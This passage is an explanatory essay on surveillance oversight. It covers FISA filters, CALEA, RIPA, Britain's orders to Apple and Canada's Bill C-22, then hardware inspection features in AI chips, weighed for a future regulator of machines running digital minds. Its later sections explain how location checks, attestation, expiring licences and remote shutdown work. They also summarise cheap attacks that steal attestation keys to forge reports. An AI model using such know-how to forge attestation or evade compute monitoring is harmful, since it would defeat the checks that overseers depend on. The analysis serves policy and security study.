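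The figures improved a great deal. The FBI's internal auditors found that 82% of the searches they sampled from before the changes complied with the rules, against 96% afterwards. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, counts the FBI's searches for Americans each year. It reported about 3 million in the year to November 2021, a large part of them from one investigation of foreign hacking, then about 119,000 the next year and 5,518 in the year to November 2024. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has since told Congress that the bureau's searches are more than 99% compliant, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*

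In March 2026, however, the court objected to search filters that let analysts pull Americans' messages out of the data without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. It still approved another year of surveillance, according to Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, which reproduces a WIRED report. Analysts ran a broad search, then used a filter to narrow the results to one person. Nobody logged the filtering as a search, so auditors had no record of it to check.

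A compliance rate covers only recorded searches. Suppose analysts log 5,000 searches in a year and 50 of them break the rules, which gives a compliance rate of 99%. If they run another 2,000 through a filter that logs nothing, all 2,000 break the rule on keeping records, and the true rate is 4,950 out of 7,000, or about 71%. These numbers are invented because the public does not know how often analysts used the filters. Some of the fall from 3 million to 5,518 may be due to analysts running searches through the filters, which did not log them.

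The reforms still seem to have reduced careless searches, since filters are unlikely to account for nearly 3 million missing searches. Changing a default takes little effort, and designers of an inspection hook could copy this one. They could also avoid the gap in the logs by having the machine that supplies the data record every readout of a digital mind, whatever tool the inspector used to request it.

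Section 702's expiry date is a weaker check than it appears, because collection can continue after the law lapses. In April 2026 the House of Representatives voted 235 to 191 to renew the law until 2029. The bill included monthly reviews of the FBI's searches for Americans' information and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. The Senate declined, by 52 votes to 47, to take up the bill, and the law lapsed in June. Collection continues under the court's last approval until 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected.

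Reformers mainly want the FBI to get a warrant before it reads Americans' messages. Goitein (2026), in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained*, calls reform overdue. In late 2026, reformers were trying to stop supporters of Section 702 from attaching its renewal to the annual defence bill, which would avoid a separate vote on warrants.

### A telephone law reaches the internet

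The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, or CALEA, requires American telephone companies to build networks that the police can tap. Salt Typhoon later broke into several of those networks. Congress exempted "information services" from the act, and the House committee's report on the bill listed internet service providers among the exempt businesses.

In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the Federal Communications Commission to extend the wiretap law to the internet. They relied on a clause letting the commission treat a business as a telephone company if its service has replaced a substantial portion of local telephone service. In August 2005 the commission used that clause to cover broadband providers and internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network, and gave them until May 2007 to comply.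 On the same day it classified broadband over telephone lines as an information service under a different statute.

Universities and others sued, but in *American Council on Education v. FCC* (2006), a federal appeals court upheld the extension by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the two statutes use different definitions, so broadband could be an information service under one and partly a telephone service under the other. Judge Harry Edwards dissented because he thought broadband was an information service and Congress had plainly exempted it.

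The commission had a reasonable case. If Ana cancels her telephone line and calls Ben over the internet, the police lose a wiretap that a judge would have approved the week before, even though the crime and the warrant are the same. A law limited to copper wires would have covered fewer calls every year. But Congress had exempted internet companies in 1994, and the commission removed that exemption 11 years later without a new vote in Congress. Opponents' only chance to reverse the change was in court, where they lost.

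The extension of CALEA had limits. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *I Obviously Believe It Can*, points out that CALEA still excludes information services, which the statute defines to include electronic messaging. The FBI argued for years that the law should reach further, but Congress did not agree. Under the act, a carrier also need not decrypt what a customer has encrypted unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the key.

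A law on mind hosts would widen in the same way, perhaps faster. If it applied to any computer able to run a digital mind, it might cover a few hundred data centres in its first year. As hardware improved, it would extend to office servers, then home computers, and eventually telephones, without an amendment or a regulator's decision. Legislators could prevent this by writing a fixed list of machines into the law, but the list would soon omit computers that could run a mind just as well.

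### Councils and the school catchment area

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) sets rules for covert methods such as following people, using informants and obtaining telephone records. Its permitted purposes included preventing any crime or disorder and protecting public health, although newspapers often called it an anti-terrorism law. Hundreds of local councils gained the right to use it. They secretly watched people to investigate dog fouling, litter and rubbish left in the street, though the act did not allow them to listen to anyone's calls.

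In early 2008 Poole Borough Council, on the south coast of England, followed Jenny Paton, her partner and their three children for about three weeks. Officials wrongly suspected that the family had lied about living in the catchment area of a popular school. In 2010 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that the council had acted unlawfully because the surveillance was not for a purpose the law allowed and was neither necessary nor proportionate.

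The dog fouling cases are harder to call misuse, because many of them were probably lawful. Dog fouling was an offence, and the act allowed covert surveillance to detect offences. Officials could therefore watch dog owners under a law that the public associated with terrorists, without abusing their powers.

In 2012 Parliament responded by requiring councils to get a magistrate's approval before using these powers, starting that November. A separate order limited their covert surveillance of people to offences that carry at least six months in prison, with an exception for selling alcohol or tobacco to children. Councils' recorded use of covert surveillance fell steeply over the following years.

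The threshold probably did more than the magistrates to prevent misuse, because a careless magistrate can approve a weak application but not one for an offence that the law excludes. In *A Question of Trust* (2015), David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, recommended that councils no longer need magistrates' approval to request communications data, such as records of who called whom. He proposed that a senior council official decide instead, after consulting the National Anti-Fraud Network, which handles such requests for councils. An independent office took over approving the requests in 2019.

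This correction came 12 years after the act and four years after the family in Poole was followed. It largely worked, although the fall in recorded use may overstate its effect. RIPA gives councils legal protection for surveillance they authorise under it, but surveillance outside the act is not automatically unlawful. A council that cannot meet the threshold may therefore watch somebody without using RIPA, at its own legal risk. That operation will not appear in the RIPA totals, so, as with the FBI's filters, the activity can continue after it has left the statistics.

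The British experience suggests that a statute on inspecting mind hosts should list a few serious harms rather than rely on a general duty on inspectors to be proportionate. If the law allowed a readout only to investigate torture, killing or unlawful copying, an inspector could not get one for a minor matter such as a digital mind's unpaid parking fines. The legislature could still add minor offences later, but it would have to amend the list openly.

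### Britain's orders to Apple

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, can also issue technical capability notices under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group challenging the power in court, describes these notices as secret orders that compel companies to change their services so that the authorities can use their surveillance powers.

Apple normally holds the keys to most of the photos, files and phone backups that customers store on iCloud, so it can comply with a warrant. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection get end-to-end encryption for nearly all of this data.

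In January 2025 the Home Office served Apple with a notice to restore access, according to Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action* (2025). The Home Office wanted to reach the encrypted iCloud data of Apple users anywhere in the world, and said it needed this to fight terrorism and child abuse. The Washington Post revealed the order in February. Later that month Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection in Britain, saying it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would.

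Apple also complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The Home Office asked the tribunal to keep the hearing of 14 March out of the published court lists, so that nobody would know it was taking place. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), dated 7 April, the judges refused to keep even the bare details secret. They wrote that a completely secret hearing would have been "a truly extraordinary step", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Court rejects Home Office bid for blanket secrecy in hearings*.

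The Home Office still would not confirm or deny that the notice existed. In July 2025 the tribunal let it keep that position and planned to hear the case on "assumed facts", with lawyers arguing as if an order like the one reported in the newspapers existed.

In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had dropped the worldwide demand. Reports that autumn described a second notice, which Britain served in September and which covered only users in Britain. Newsbomb's *Apple*, a Greek news report citing Reuters, also describes Britain withdrawing the first demand after talks with Washington and replacing it with a narrower one.

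In February 2026 the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection and public access to official records, ruled that the Home Office could keep refusing to confirm or deny the notice in response to a freedom of information request (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)). The ruling relied on an exemption for information about security bodies, which does not require weighing the public interest. By August 2026 Apple had brought a second complaint to the tribunal, challenging the Home Secretary's power to issue such notices.

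On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected the government's refusal to confirm the notice. According to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*, the tribunal found that the government had not shown that admitting the notice would damage national security, and it stated that the Home Office had given Apple one. Rebel News' *Tribunal tells Home Office it can no longer hide* (2026), which relies on another outlet's report of the judgment, says the judges inferred that ministers, senior officials or their advisers had authorised briefings confirming the order to two newspapers, even though the government was refusing to confirm it in court.

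The ruling left the notice in force and did not decide whether it was lawful. The tribunal kept some related rulings sealed and has not yet decided how much of the notice's contents the public may see. Apple users in Britain still cannot get Advanced Data Protection. TechRadar's *A victory for privacy* reports that a final hearing is expected in 2027. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, has called on the government to withdraw the notice immediately.

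The only large correction so far narrowed the order's reach from the whole world to Britain, and it appears to have come from diplomatic pressure. The American government objected because the order covered its own citizens, and it had the influence to prevail. Users in other countries, such as France and Kenya, benefited by luck, since Apple might still face the worldwide order if a less influential government had complained instead.

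### Canada's Bill C-22

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-22 on 12 March 2026. Its second part would require companies to build and maintain the means to answer lawful demands for data. The Government of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2026) explains that the existing rule is a licence condition from 1995 that covers only voice telephone calls. A court can order an internet company to hand over messages, but no law requires the company to have a system that can produce them. The government says investigations have stalled as a result.

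Under the bill, regulations would set standing requirements for "core providers", likely to include telephone and satellite companies. They could also make these providers keep metadata (records of who communicated, when and where), but not the content of messages, web-browsing history or social media activity. Separately, the public safety minister could issue a confidential order demanding a specific capability from any electronic service provider, if the Intelligence Commissioner approved.

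The government says that this part of the bill creates no new interception powers. A spokesperson for Public Safety Minister Gary Anandasangaree also denied that it requires companies to weaken encryption or introduce backdoors, according to the Toronto Star article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Bill C–22 Can Be Corrected*. The bill's text partly supports this denial, because a company need not comply with an order that would make it introduce a "systemic vulnerability" or stop it from fixing one.

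Members of parliament added further limits in June, set out in the House of Commons public safety committee's *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (2026). They cut the maximum period for keeping metadata from a year to six months and capped the minister's orders at two years. They also added CALEA's rule that a provider must decrypt only if it supplied the encryption and has the key. According to Geist's *Midnight Madness* (2026), the House then passed the bill without further debate or a recorded vote.

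Critics focus on the bill's definition of a systemic vulnerability, which excludes any risk that relates only to the information of people under a warrant. The bill does not clearly settle whether this exclusion covers the silent participant that Levy and Robinson proposed, an invisible police device added to a suspect's conversation. The government could say that the device exposes only the suspect, while the company could say that the code for adding it is in every customer's program and endangers them all. Much of this argument would take place in secret. Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026) use the phrase "backdoors by another name" in the subtitle of *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III*, although elsewhere in the series they call a new Canadian law on lawful access long overdue.

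The Canadian Bar Association objects that the government has not shown that the new powers are necessary or cited investigations that the present law hindered. EFF, which organised comments against Clipper, warns that bigger stores of metadata will attract thieves. Tamir Israel of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association thinks secrecy is the deeper problem, because neither the public nor the wider technical community could examine the minister's orders (Global News' *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes*).

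The bill's aims also grew while parliament was considering it. In *Doubling Down on Metadata*, Geist (2026) notes that the government's previous attempt, Bill C-2, had no clause on keeping metadata, but the sponsor of C-22 in the Senate now calls metadata retention "the essential part of this bill". The government says the earlier bill implied some retention and the new one makes it explicit. Officials told senators that they want companies to start keeping data such as the signals between telephones and cell towers.

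A Senate committee made 11 amendments to the lawful access bill C-22 in November. The most important would require ministers to be satisfied that each obligation is necessary and proportionate. The committee adopted it despite objections from the police and the bill's sponsor. It also stopped tying the definition of a systemic vulnerability to international technical standards, but kept the exclusion for people under a warrant. Industry groups welcomed the changes but said serious problems remained, according to HeadTopics' *Senate committee amends Liberal lawful access bill C-22 to strengthen privacy safeguards*.

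On the last day of debate, Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed to bar the government from using this part of the bill to make any company remove or weaken encryption. Senator Tony Dean opposed the proposal, saying it would erode police access and was also unnecessary because the bill did not affect end-to-end encryption. When a colleague asked how it could be both, he replied, "I obviously believe it can." The Senate rejected the proposal by 49 votes to 13. If the bill does not affect end-to-end encryption, as the government said, the proposal would have reduced police access very little.

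The Senate passed the bill on 3 December 2026 by 58 votes to 6. As of 4 December it was not yet law, because the House of Commons still had to accept or reject the Senate's changes.

### The EU's scanning proposal

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to search for child abuse material, including in end-to-end encrypted messages. In practice, this would have required client-side scanning. After years of opposition, the EU's member governments agreed in November 2025 on a version that made scanning voluntary. Voluntary scanning began in 2021 under a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules. The exemption was due to end in 2024, but legislators extended it to April 2026.

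### How secrecy delays correction

The British government served its first notice on Apple in January 2025 and had to admit to a notice 22 months later, in November 2026. Since the first notice, the tribunal has heard arguments about whether to list a hearing, whether to name the parties and whether to acknowledge a fact that newspapers had been reporting since February 2025. It had to hear those arguments before anyone could decide whether the order was justified. Judges will not rule until 2027 on whether the power is lawful.

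Governments do have reasons for secrecy. The Canadian government says that confidential orders avoid tipping off the people under investigation. The Home Office's witness told the tribunal that refusing to confirm or deny works only if officials do it consistently, since if they sometimes issued denials, people would take any later refusal as confirmation. This is a good argument for hiding the names of suspects, but a weaker one for hiding a change to a product with millions of users, because a criminal who learns that Apple can read British backups still doesn't know whether the police are reading his.

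Some corrections happened despite the secrecy. The FBI began reforming its searches in 2021, about two years before the public could read the court's opinion on them. The Justice Department's reviewers and the court could examine the searches, and the court could refuse to renew the programme. Secret oversight can evidently work when the overseers see the raw record and can stop what they find. It worked less well with the filters, which left no record for the overseers to examine. The government's own 180-day target for reviewing the court's ruling on the filters passed in September 2026, and the ruling remained unpublished.

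A regulator of mind hosts could follow the same division. It could publish the design of the inspection hook, the list of purposes and the number of inspections, and keep secret only which machine it will visit next. Owners would then know the hook existed and could challenge it in court before an inspector used it on their machines.

### Withdrawing the product

Apple removed the feature that blocked the access required by the notice, rather than building that access or openly defying the notice. New customers in Britain now store their backups under keys that Apple holds, so Apple can supply the contents when it receives a valid order.

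The government therefore got much of what it wanted from British users, and Apple did not have to build a way into Advanced Data Protection for the rest of the world. But a targeted power to read a few suspects' data left the British customers who wanted the protection more exposed to anyone who breaks into Apple's systems, though nearly all of them were presumably under no suspicion.

Smaller companies may leave altogether. Signal, which runs an end-to-end encrypted messaging service, has told Canadian legislators that it would leave the country rather than compromise that service. NordVPN, which sells encrypted internet connections, has said it would leave too, according to BetaKit's *Bill C-22 passes third reading after Liberals adopt measures to limit debate*. Apple and Meta have asked for changes to the bill. Such threats are easy to make before a vote, and some companies would probably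 stay. But Apple carried out its withdrawal within weeks of receiving the order, even though the market was large and profitable.

Withdrawing a service puts pressure on a government because voters lose something they like. The company also loses customers, so it is more likely to withdraw when its reputation for security is worth more than the lost sales. A telephone company that owns cables in the ground can't leave in the same way, which may be one reason wiretap laws for telephone networks have lasted so long.

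The owner of a mind host might respond to an inspection law meant to protect digital minds by moving them to a country with no inspectors, or by deleting them if moving cost too much. The minds would have even less choice than Apple's customers in Britain, who can buy another product if they lose encrypted backups. A government could forbid the export or deletion of minds, but it would need to know that they existed. It would therefore have to start inspecting before it announced the law, or accept that some minds would be gone by the time inspectors arrived.

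### Cases that never reach a court or an auditor

Jenny Paton's family could complain because they knew the council had followed them. Most people under secret surveillance never find out, so court records cover only the few who learned of it through a leak, a prosecution or an official's mistake. If a tribunal upholds only a handful of complaints each year, officials may be careful, or their targets may not know they were watched.

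Audits can detect misuse that the victim does not know about, but they measure whether officials followed the rules. An FBI search that follows every procedure counts as compliant even if it was useless or the rule was too loose. The councils that lawfully watched dog owners would also have passed an audit. Compliance rates also do not show motive. In 2023, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government watchdog, described how an NSA analyst had searched Section 702 data for two people he had met through online dating. Those searches are far more troubling than one with a forgotten checkbox, but each counts the same in the compliance rate.

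Evidence of the benefits is just as hard to find. The US government's 60% figure measures how often Section 702 appears in the president's briefing, not how many plots the FBI's searches for Americans helped to stop. The drop of more than 99% in those searches could have helped show their value, but there is no public measure of crimes missed or attacks prevented to compare it with. It is therefore unclear whether most of the searches were worthless or investigators lost something useful.

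The gap in the record could be even wider for digital minds. The owner or an inspector can resume a mind from a saved snapshot of its state. If a corrupt inspector paused a mind, took what he wanted and restored the mind from a snapshot made an hour earlier, the victim would not remember the inspection and so would not know to complain.

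## Inspection features in AI chips

AI accelerators are processors that do the heavy arithmetic behind modern AI systems. Several research groups have proposed features that would let a government check where an accelerator is, what it runs or whether it may run at all. The groups want to stop people from smuggling chips past US export controls, or to let rival countries verify a treaty on AI. But the same kind of chip might well run a digital mind, and these features are the closest thing anyone is developing to a built-in way to inspect computers that run digital minds.

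*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes an early and detailed case for the idea. It argues that export controls must be very broad to work, which hurts American companies, and that smugglers evade them anyway. Rules built into the chips could target particular buyers and uses.

Much of the technology for building inspection features into AI chips already exists. iPhones use on-chip checks to block unauthorised apps, Google uses them to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and some multiplayer games require a security module that catches cheats. A government could build an inspection feature largely from parts that buyers already own, whereas Clipper needed special hardware that few people wanted.

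### Five features and their secrets

The least intrusive feature is a location check. A server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a private key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres between server and chip. If a server in Singapore gets its answer in 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. The owner can delay a reply but cannot speed one up, so to make the chip seem nearer than it is, he would have to extract the private key and give it to a computer in Singapore.

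*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that such a check could also help honest owners show that their chips had not gone to a banned buyer. A regulator of computers that run digital minds would learn nothing about those minds from the check.

With a signed usage count, a chip records how much computation it has done and signs the total, so that a developer can, for example, credibly report a training run above a legal threshold. The total is a poor guide to how many minds a machine holds. Suppose a humanlike mind needs 10^15 operations a second, a common guess that could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. One mind at ordinary speed would then use about 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day. A daily total 1,000 times larger could come from 1,000 minds, one mind running 1,000 times faster, or unrelated work such as weather forecasting.

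*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2024) examines a blunter limit called a fixed set, which stops chips from joining a larger cluster than the maker approved. This would hinder the training of a very large AI system, but it would not enforce a cap on copies if each mind fitted on a few chips, because an owner could buy more small clusters.

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about what it is or what software it is running. It relies on a hash, a short string computed from a file, which changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the file. (The perceptual hashes used to scan photos tolerate small changes, but this kind does not.) Suppose a regulator wants to know whether Ben's server is running an approved program:

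1. When the server starts, a small piece of permanent code computes the hash of the firmware before running it. The firmware does the same for the next program, and so on up to the one that matters.
2. The regulator sends a random number, so that Ben cannot replay an old answer.
3. The chip signs the random number and the hashes with a private key that it has held since the factory.
4. The regulator uses the maker's certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip, then looks for the hashes on a list of approved programs.

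The program can run in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the processor that encrypts its memory and blocks access even by the machine's operator. CNAS responds to privacy concerns by arguing that this lets the regulator trust the report without the user having to reveal sensitive data.

Attestation identifies a program when it loads, but this may reveal little about a mind. Two servers running the same brain emulation software would return the same hashes even if one held a contented person and the other a tortured one. A regulator could also require a hash of the mind's starting state, but a mind changes with every thought, so the hash would soon be out of date.

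A fourth feature is a licence that expires. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes chips that stop working without a current licence from a regulator. A firmware update could add this design, and some existing chips might support it within a year. Attackers might defeat a firmware check at a single point, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into future chips, each of which would check the licence independently.

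Remote shutdown, the most intrusive feature, stops a chip on command. It is faster than waiting for a licence to expire, but the owner can defeat it by unplugging the network cable. A chip with an expiring licence eventually stops if it is disconnected, because it cannot renew the licence. Expiry is therefore the better tool against someone secretly holding a digital mind captive, although it also stops the mind from running.

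| Feature | Main secret | Who holds it | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip's private key | The chip | Make a smuggled chip appear to be somewhere legal |
| Signed usage count | The chip's private key | The chip | Report false totals |
| Attestation | The chip's private key, and the maker's key for certifying chips | The chip and the maker | Impersonate one machine with the chip's key, or invent any number of "genuine" machines with the maker's |
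| Expiring licence | The key that signs licences | The maker or a regulator | Keep banned chips running |
| Remote shutdown | The key that signs commands | The maker or a regulator | Stop every machine that obeys the key |

None of these keys lets a thief read a mind directly, which is an advantage over key escrow. But a thief could still harm a mind by using a stolen chip key to forge an attestation. A careful digital mind, or its guardian, might ask a new host for attestation before moving there, and the forgery would make the thief's own machine appear safe.

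Hackers could stop chips without stealing the licensing office's key, by knocking the office offline. If each licence lasts 90 days and renewals are spread evenly, a nine-day outage would stop about 10% of the chips. If licences last a week, the same outage would stop all of them. Short licences let a regulator act quickly against an offender, but they also make everybody else more dependent on the office.

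One remedy is to require several parties to approve each licence, which *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests for international use. Suppose three governments each hold a key, any two keys can sign a licence, and each government has an independent 2% chance of having its key stolen in a given year. The chance that a thief gets at least two keys that year is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%, compared with 2% for a single key. But the chances will not be independent if all three governments buy the same equipment, and Salt Typhoon got into nine companies in one campaign. Two governments that fell out with the third could also refuse to license its chips.

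### Designs for treaties

The most ambitious proposals are for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, describe a second processor, attached to the accelerator, that produces verifiable claims about what the accelerator has done and will do. They think its main advantages are in international governance. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in the earlier *Interim Report*, describe an open-source design that outsiders can audit, with rules that several parties jointly set and update. An open design would at least avoid repeating the problem with TEA1, a police radio cipher whose weakness stayed secret for a quarter of a century.

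According to the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), decision-makers should have as much flexibility as possible to change the rules without changing the hardware. The rules might limit the type and size of computations or require a licence. CNAS also sees it as an advantage that a government could apply new export rules through a software update and would not have to use the chips' features immediately.

Being able to reprogram inspection features is useful for repairing a flaw or dropping a foolish rule, but it also makes mission creep easier. The United States needed 11 years, a regulator's ruling and a court case to extend its telephone wiretap law to broadband. A government with a programmable inspection feature in every computer that runs digital minds could switch from looking for torture to looking for unpaid taxes overnight. Joint control by several countries would make this harder, but a domestic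 inspectorate would probably answer to only one government.

Treaty proposals show that a regulator would need much more than the chips themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training. The coalition would enforce the limit by tracking AI chips and verifying how their owners use them. CNAS also wants a register of who owns data centre chips, and physical inspections where necessary.

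In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The group accepts that the deal would miss some chips. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, even if American enforcement was also competent.

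The median estimate of hidden computing power was equivalent to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. That might be tolerable under a treaty meant to keep a secret project from overtaking everyone else. But if a humanlike mind needs 10^15 operations a second, these chips could run 1.5 million minds at ordinary speed. A law against torture should tolerate far less hidden computing power than a treaty against an arms race, because each hidden machine can hold a victim.

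Monitoring is also easier when the activity needs many chips. A critic of *AI 2040* argues that regulating giant clusters will not be enough if researchers find a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Others in the same discussion think this unlikely, because most progress in algorithms has depended on large-scale computing. The critic's worry seems stronger for mind hosts, because running a copy of a digital mind might take much less computing than creating the first one, even if that took a huge data centre. A regime that covered only specialised chips would then miss more copies as ordinary computers improved.

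Someone also has to verify the chips themselves. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to confirm that a factory made a chip exactly as designed, and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. A country that distrusts American chips would want this assurance before accepting an American inspection feature, and a digital mind that had to run on such a chip might want it too.

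CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. The new chips could then take another four years to replace enough of the old ones. A government that waited until digital minds existed before ordering inspection features might therefore wait most of a decade before enough of the computers running those minds had them.

### Nvidia, China and the Chip Security Act

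The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require the mildest of these features, a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism, for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that companies could comply through site inspections, sworn declarations or signals from the chips. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

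At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely, but it did not cite a test of the H20.

Nvidia denied it. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which was also aimed at American policymakers. Reber had worked on cybersecurity for the US government, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). He wrote that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia's chips are in medical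 scanners, air traffic systems and self-driving cars, so anyone who stole a shutdown key could do a great deal of damage.

Reber also cited the Clipper chip as a precedent. He was right that escrow concentrates risk, but he described the research loosely. He wrote that the flaws could let malicious parties tamper with the software, whereas the best-known flaw, which Blaze found, let users evade the wiretap and did not expose their calls to anyone. Frankel and Yung's attack, which could lead the police to obtain an innocent person's key, would have supported his argument better.

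Nvidia has a commercial interest in this debate, because a Chinese company that expects Washington to switch off its computers has a good reason to buy Chinese chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to the China region in the three months to October 2026. This interest is a reason to be wary of the company's claims about what is feasible, but it does not refute Reber's argument about kill switches, which agrees with what independent cryptographers have said since 1997.

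Nvidia has reportedly given Congress conflicting accounts of whether its chips can be tracked. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), citing the news site Semafor, reports that Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that location tracking would need entirely new technology and would still be easy to fool. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements of a chip-tracking bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

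By then Nvidia had its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025 as a tool that customers could choose to install to monitor their chips. The software estimates a chip's location partly from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which also reports that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now have to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further and said it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) adds that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips.

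Fleet Intelligence began as an optional maintenance tool and became compulsory for a class of customers within a year, before Congress had passed any law. Reber had distinguished hardware backdoors from optional software that the user controls. Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for those customers, though it is still software and nothing suggests it can turn a chip off.

Supporters of on-chip governance reply that a location check is not a backdoor. CNAS writes that its proposals need neither secret monitoring nor insecure "back doors", and the Chip Security Act would not let anyone disable a chip. They are right about the check itself. It reads no data and stops no computation, and the owner can know about it from the start. It mainly exposes the machine's location, which is more sensitive when the machine runs digital minds, because a register of where a country's digital minds run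 would help a kidnapper find them.

The critics have a stronger case about future legislation. The bill also tells the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Foster has said that next year he will propose a stricter law, under which operators of advanced processors would need a licence and each processor would have to verify it before connecting. Congress may reject that proposal, but if it passes, the legal requirement will move from the first row of the table to the fourth, and some chips might need only a firmware update to comply.

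As of 4 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act by November, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it at that time. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed to put it in the final version. Congress still had to pass that bill, and it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

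### When the owner is the suspect

The features in the table work only if the chip's owner cannot extract its secrets. Engineers call a component trusted hardware if its secrets and behaviour are meant to stay secure even against the machine's owner. CNAS warned in 2024 that commercial versions usually do not resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and experiments published in 2025 showed that attacks can succeed with quite modest resources.

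In the experiments, researchers attacked the sealed areas of Intel and AMD server processors by placing a small device between the processor and the memory. These processors encrypt what they store in memory.

| Work | Processors affected | Rough cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Battering RAM*, De Meulemeester and colleagues | Intel and AMD servers with the older DDR4 memory | $50 | Readable data from Intel's sealed area, and false attestation on AMD |
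| *WireTap*, Seto and colleagues | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An attestation key |
| *TEE.fail*, Chuang and colleagues | Intel and AMD servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys and other private keys |

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a statement that a program is running inside a sealed area when it is running in the open or on a different machine. *TEE.fail* also showed that this undermines the protection of Nvidia's accelerators, which rely on the server processor beside them for part of their attestation.

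Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand such physical attacks, and AMD said it did not plan to release a fix. That limit makes sense for the main customers for these features, who rent computers from a large cloud provider and want protection from hackers or a dishonest employee. The provider has guards and cameras, and it would lose its business if customers caught it opening their machines. Memory encryption that also resisted these attacks would be slower or more expensive, and most customers would choose speed over the added protection.

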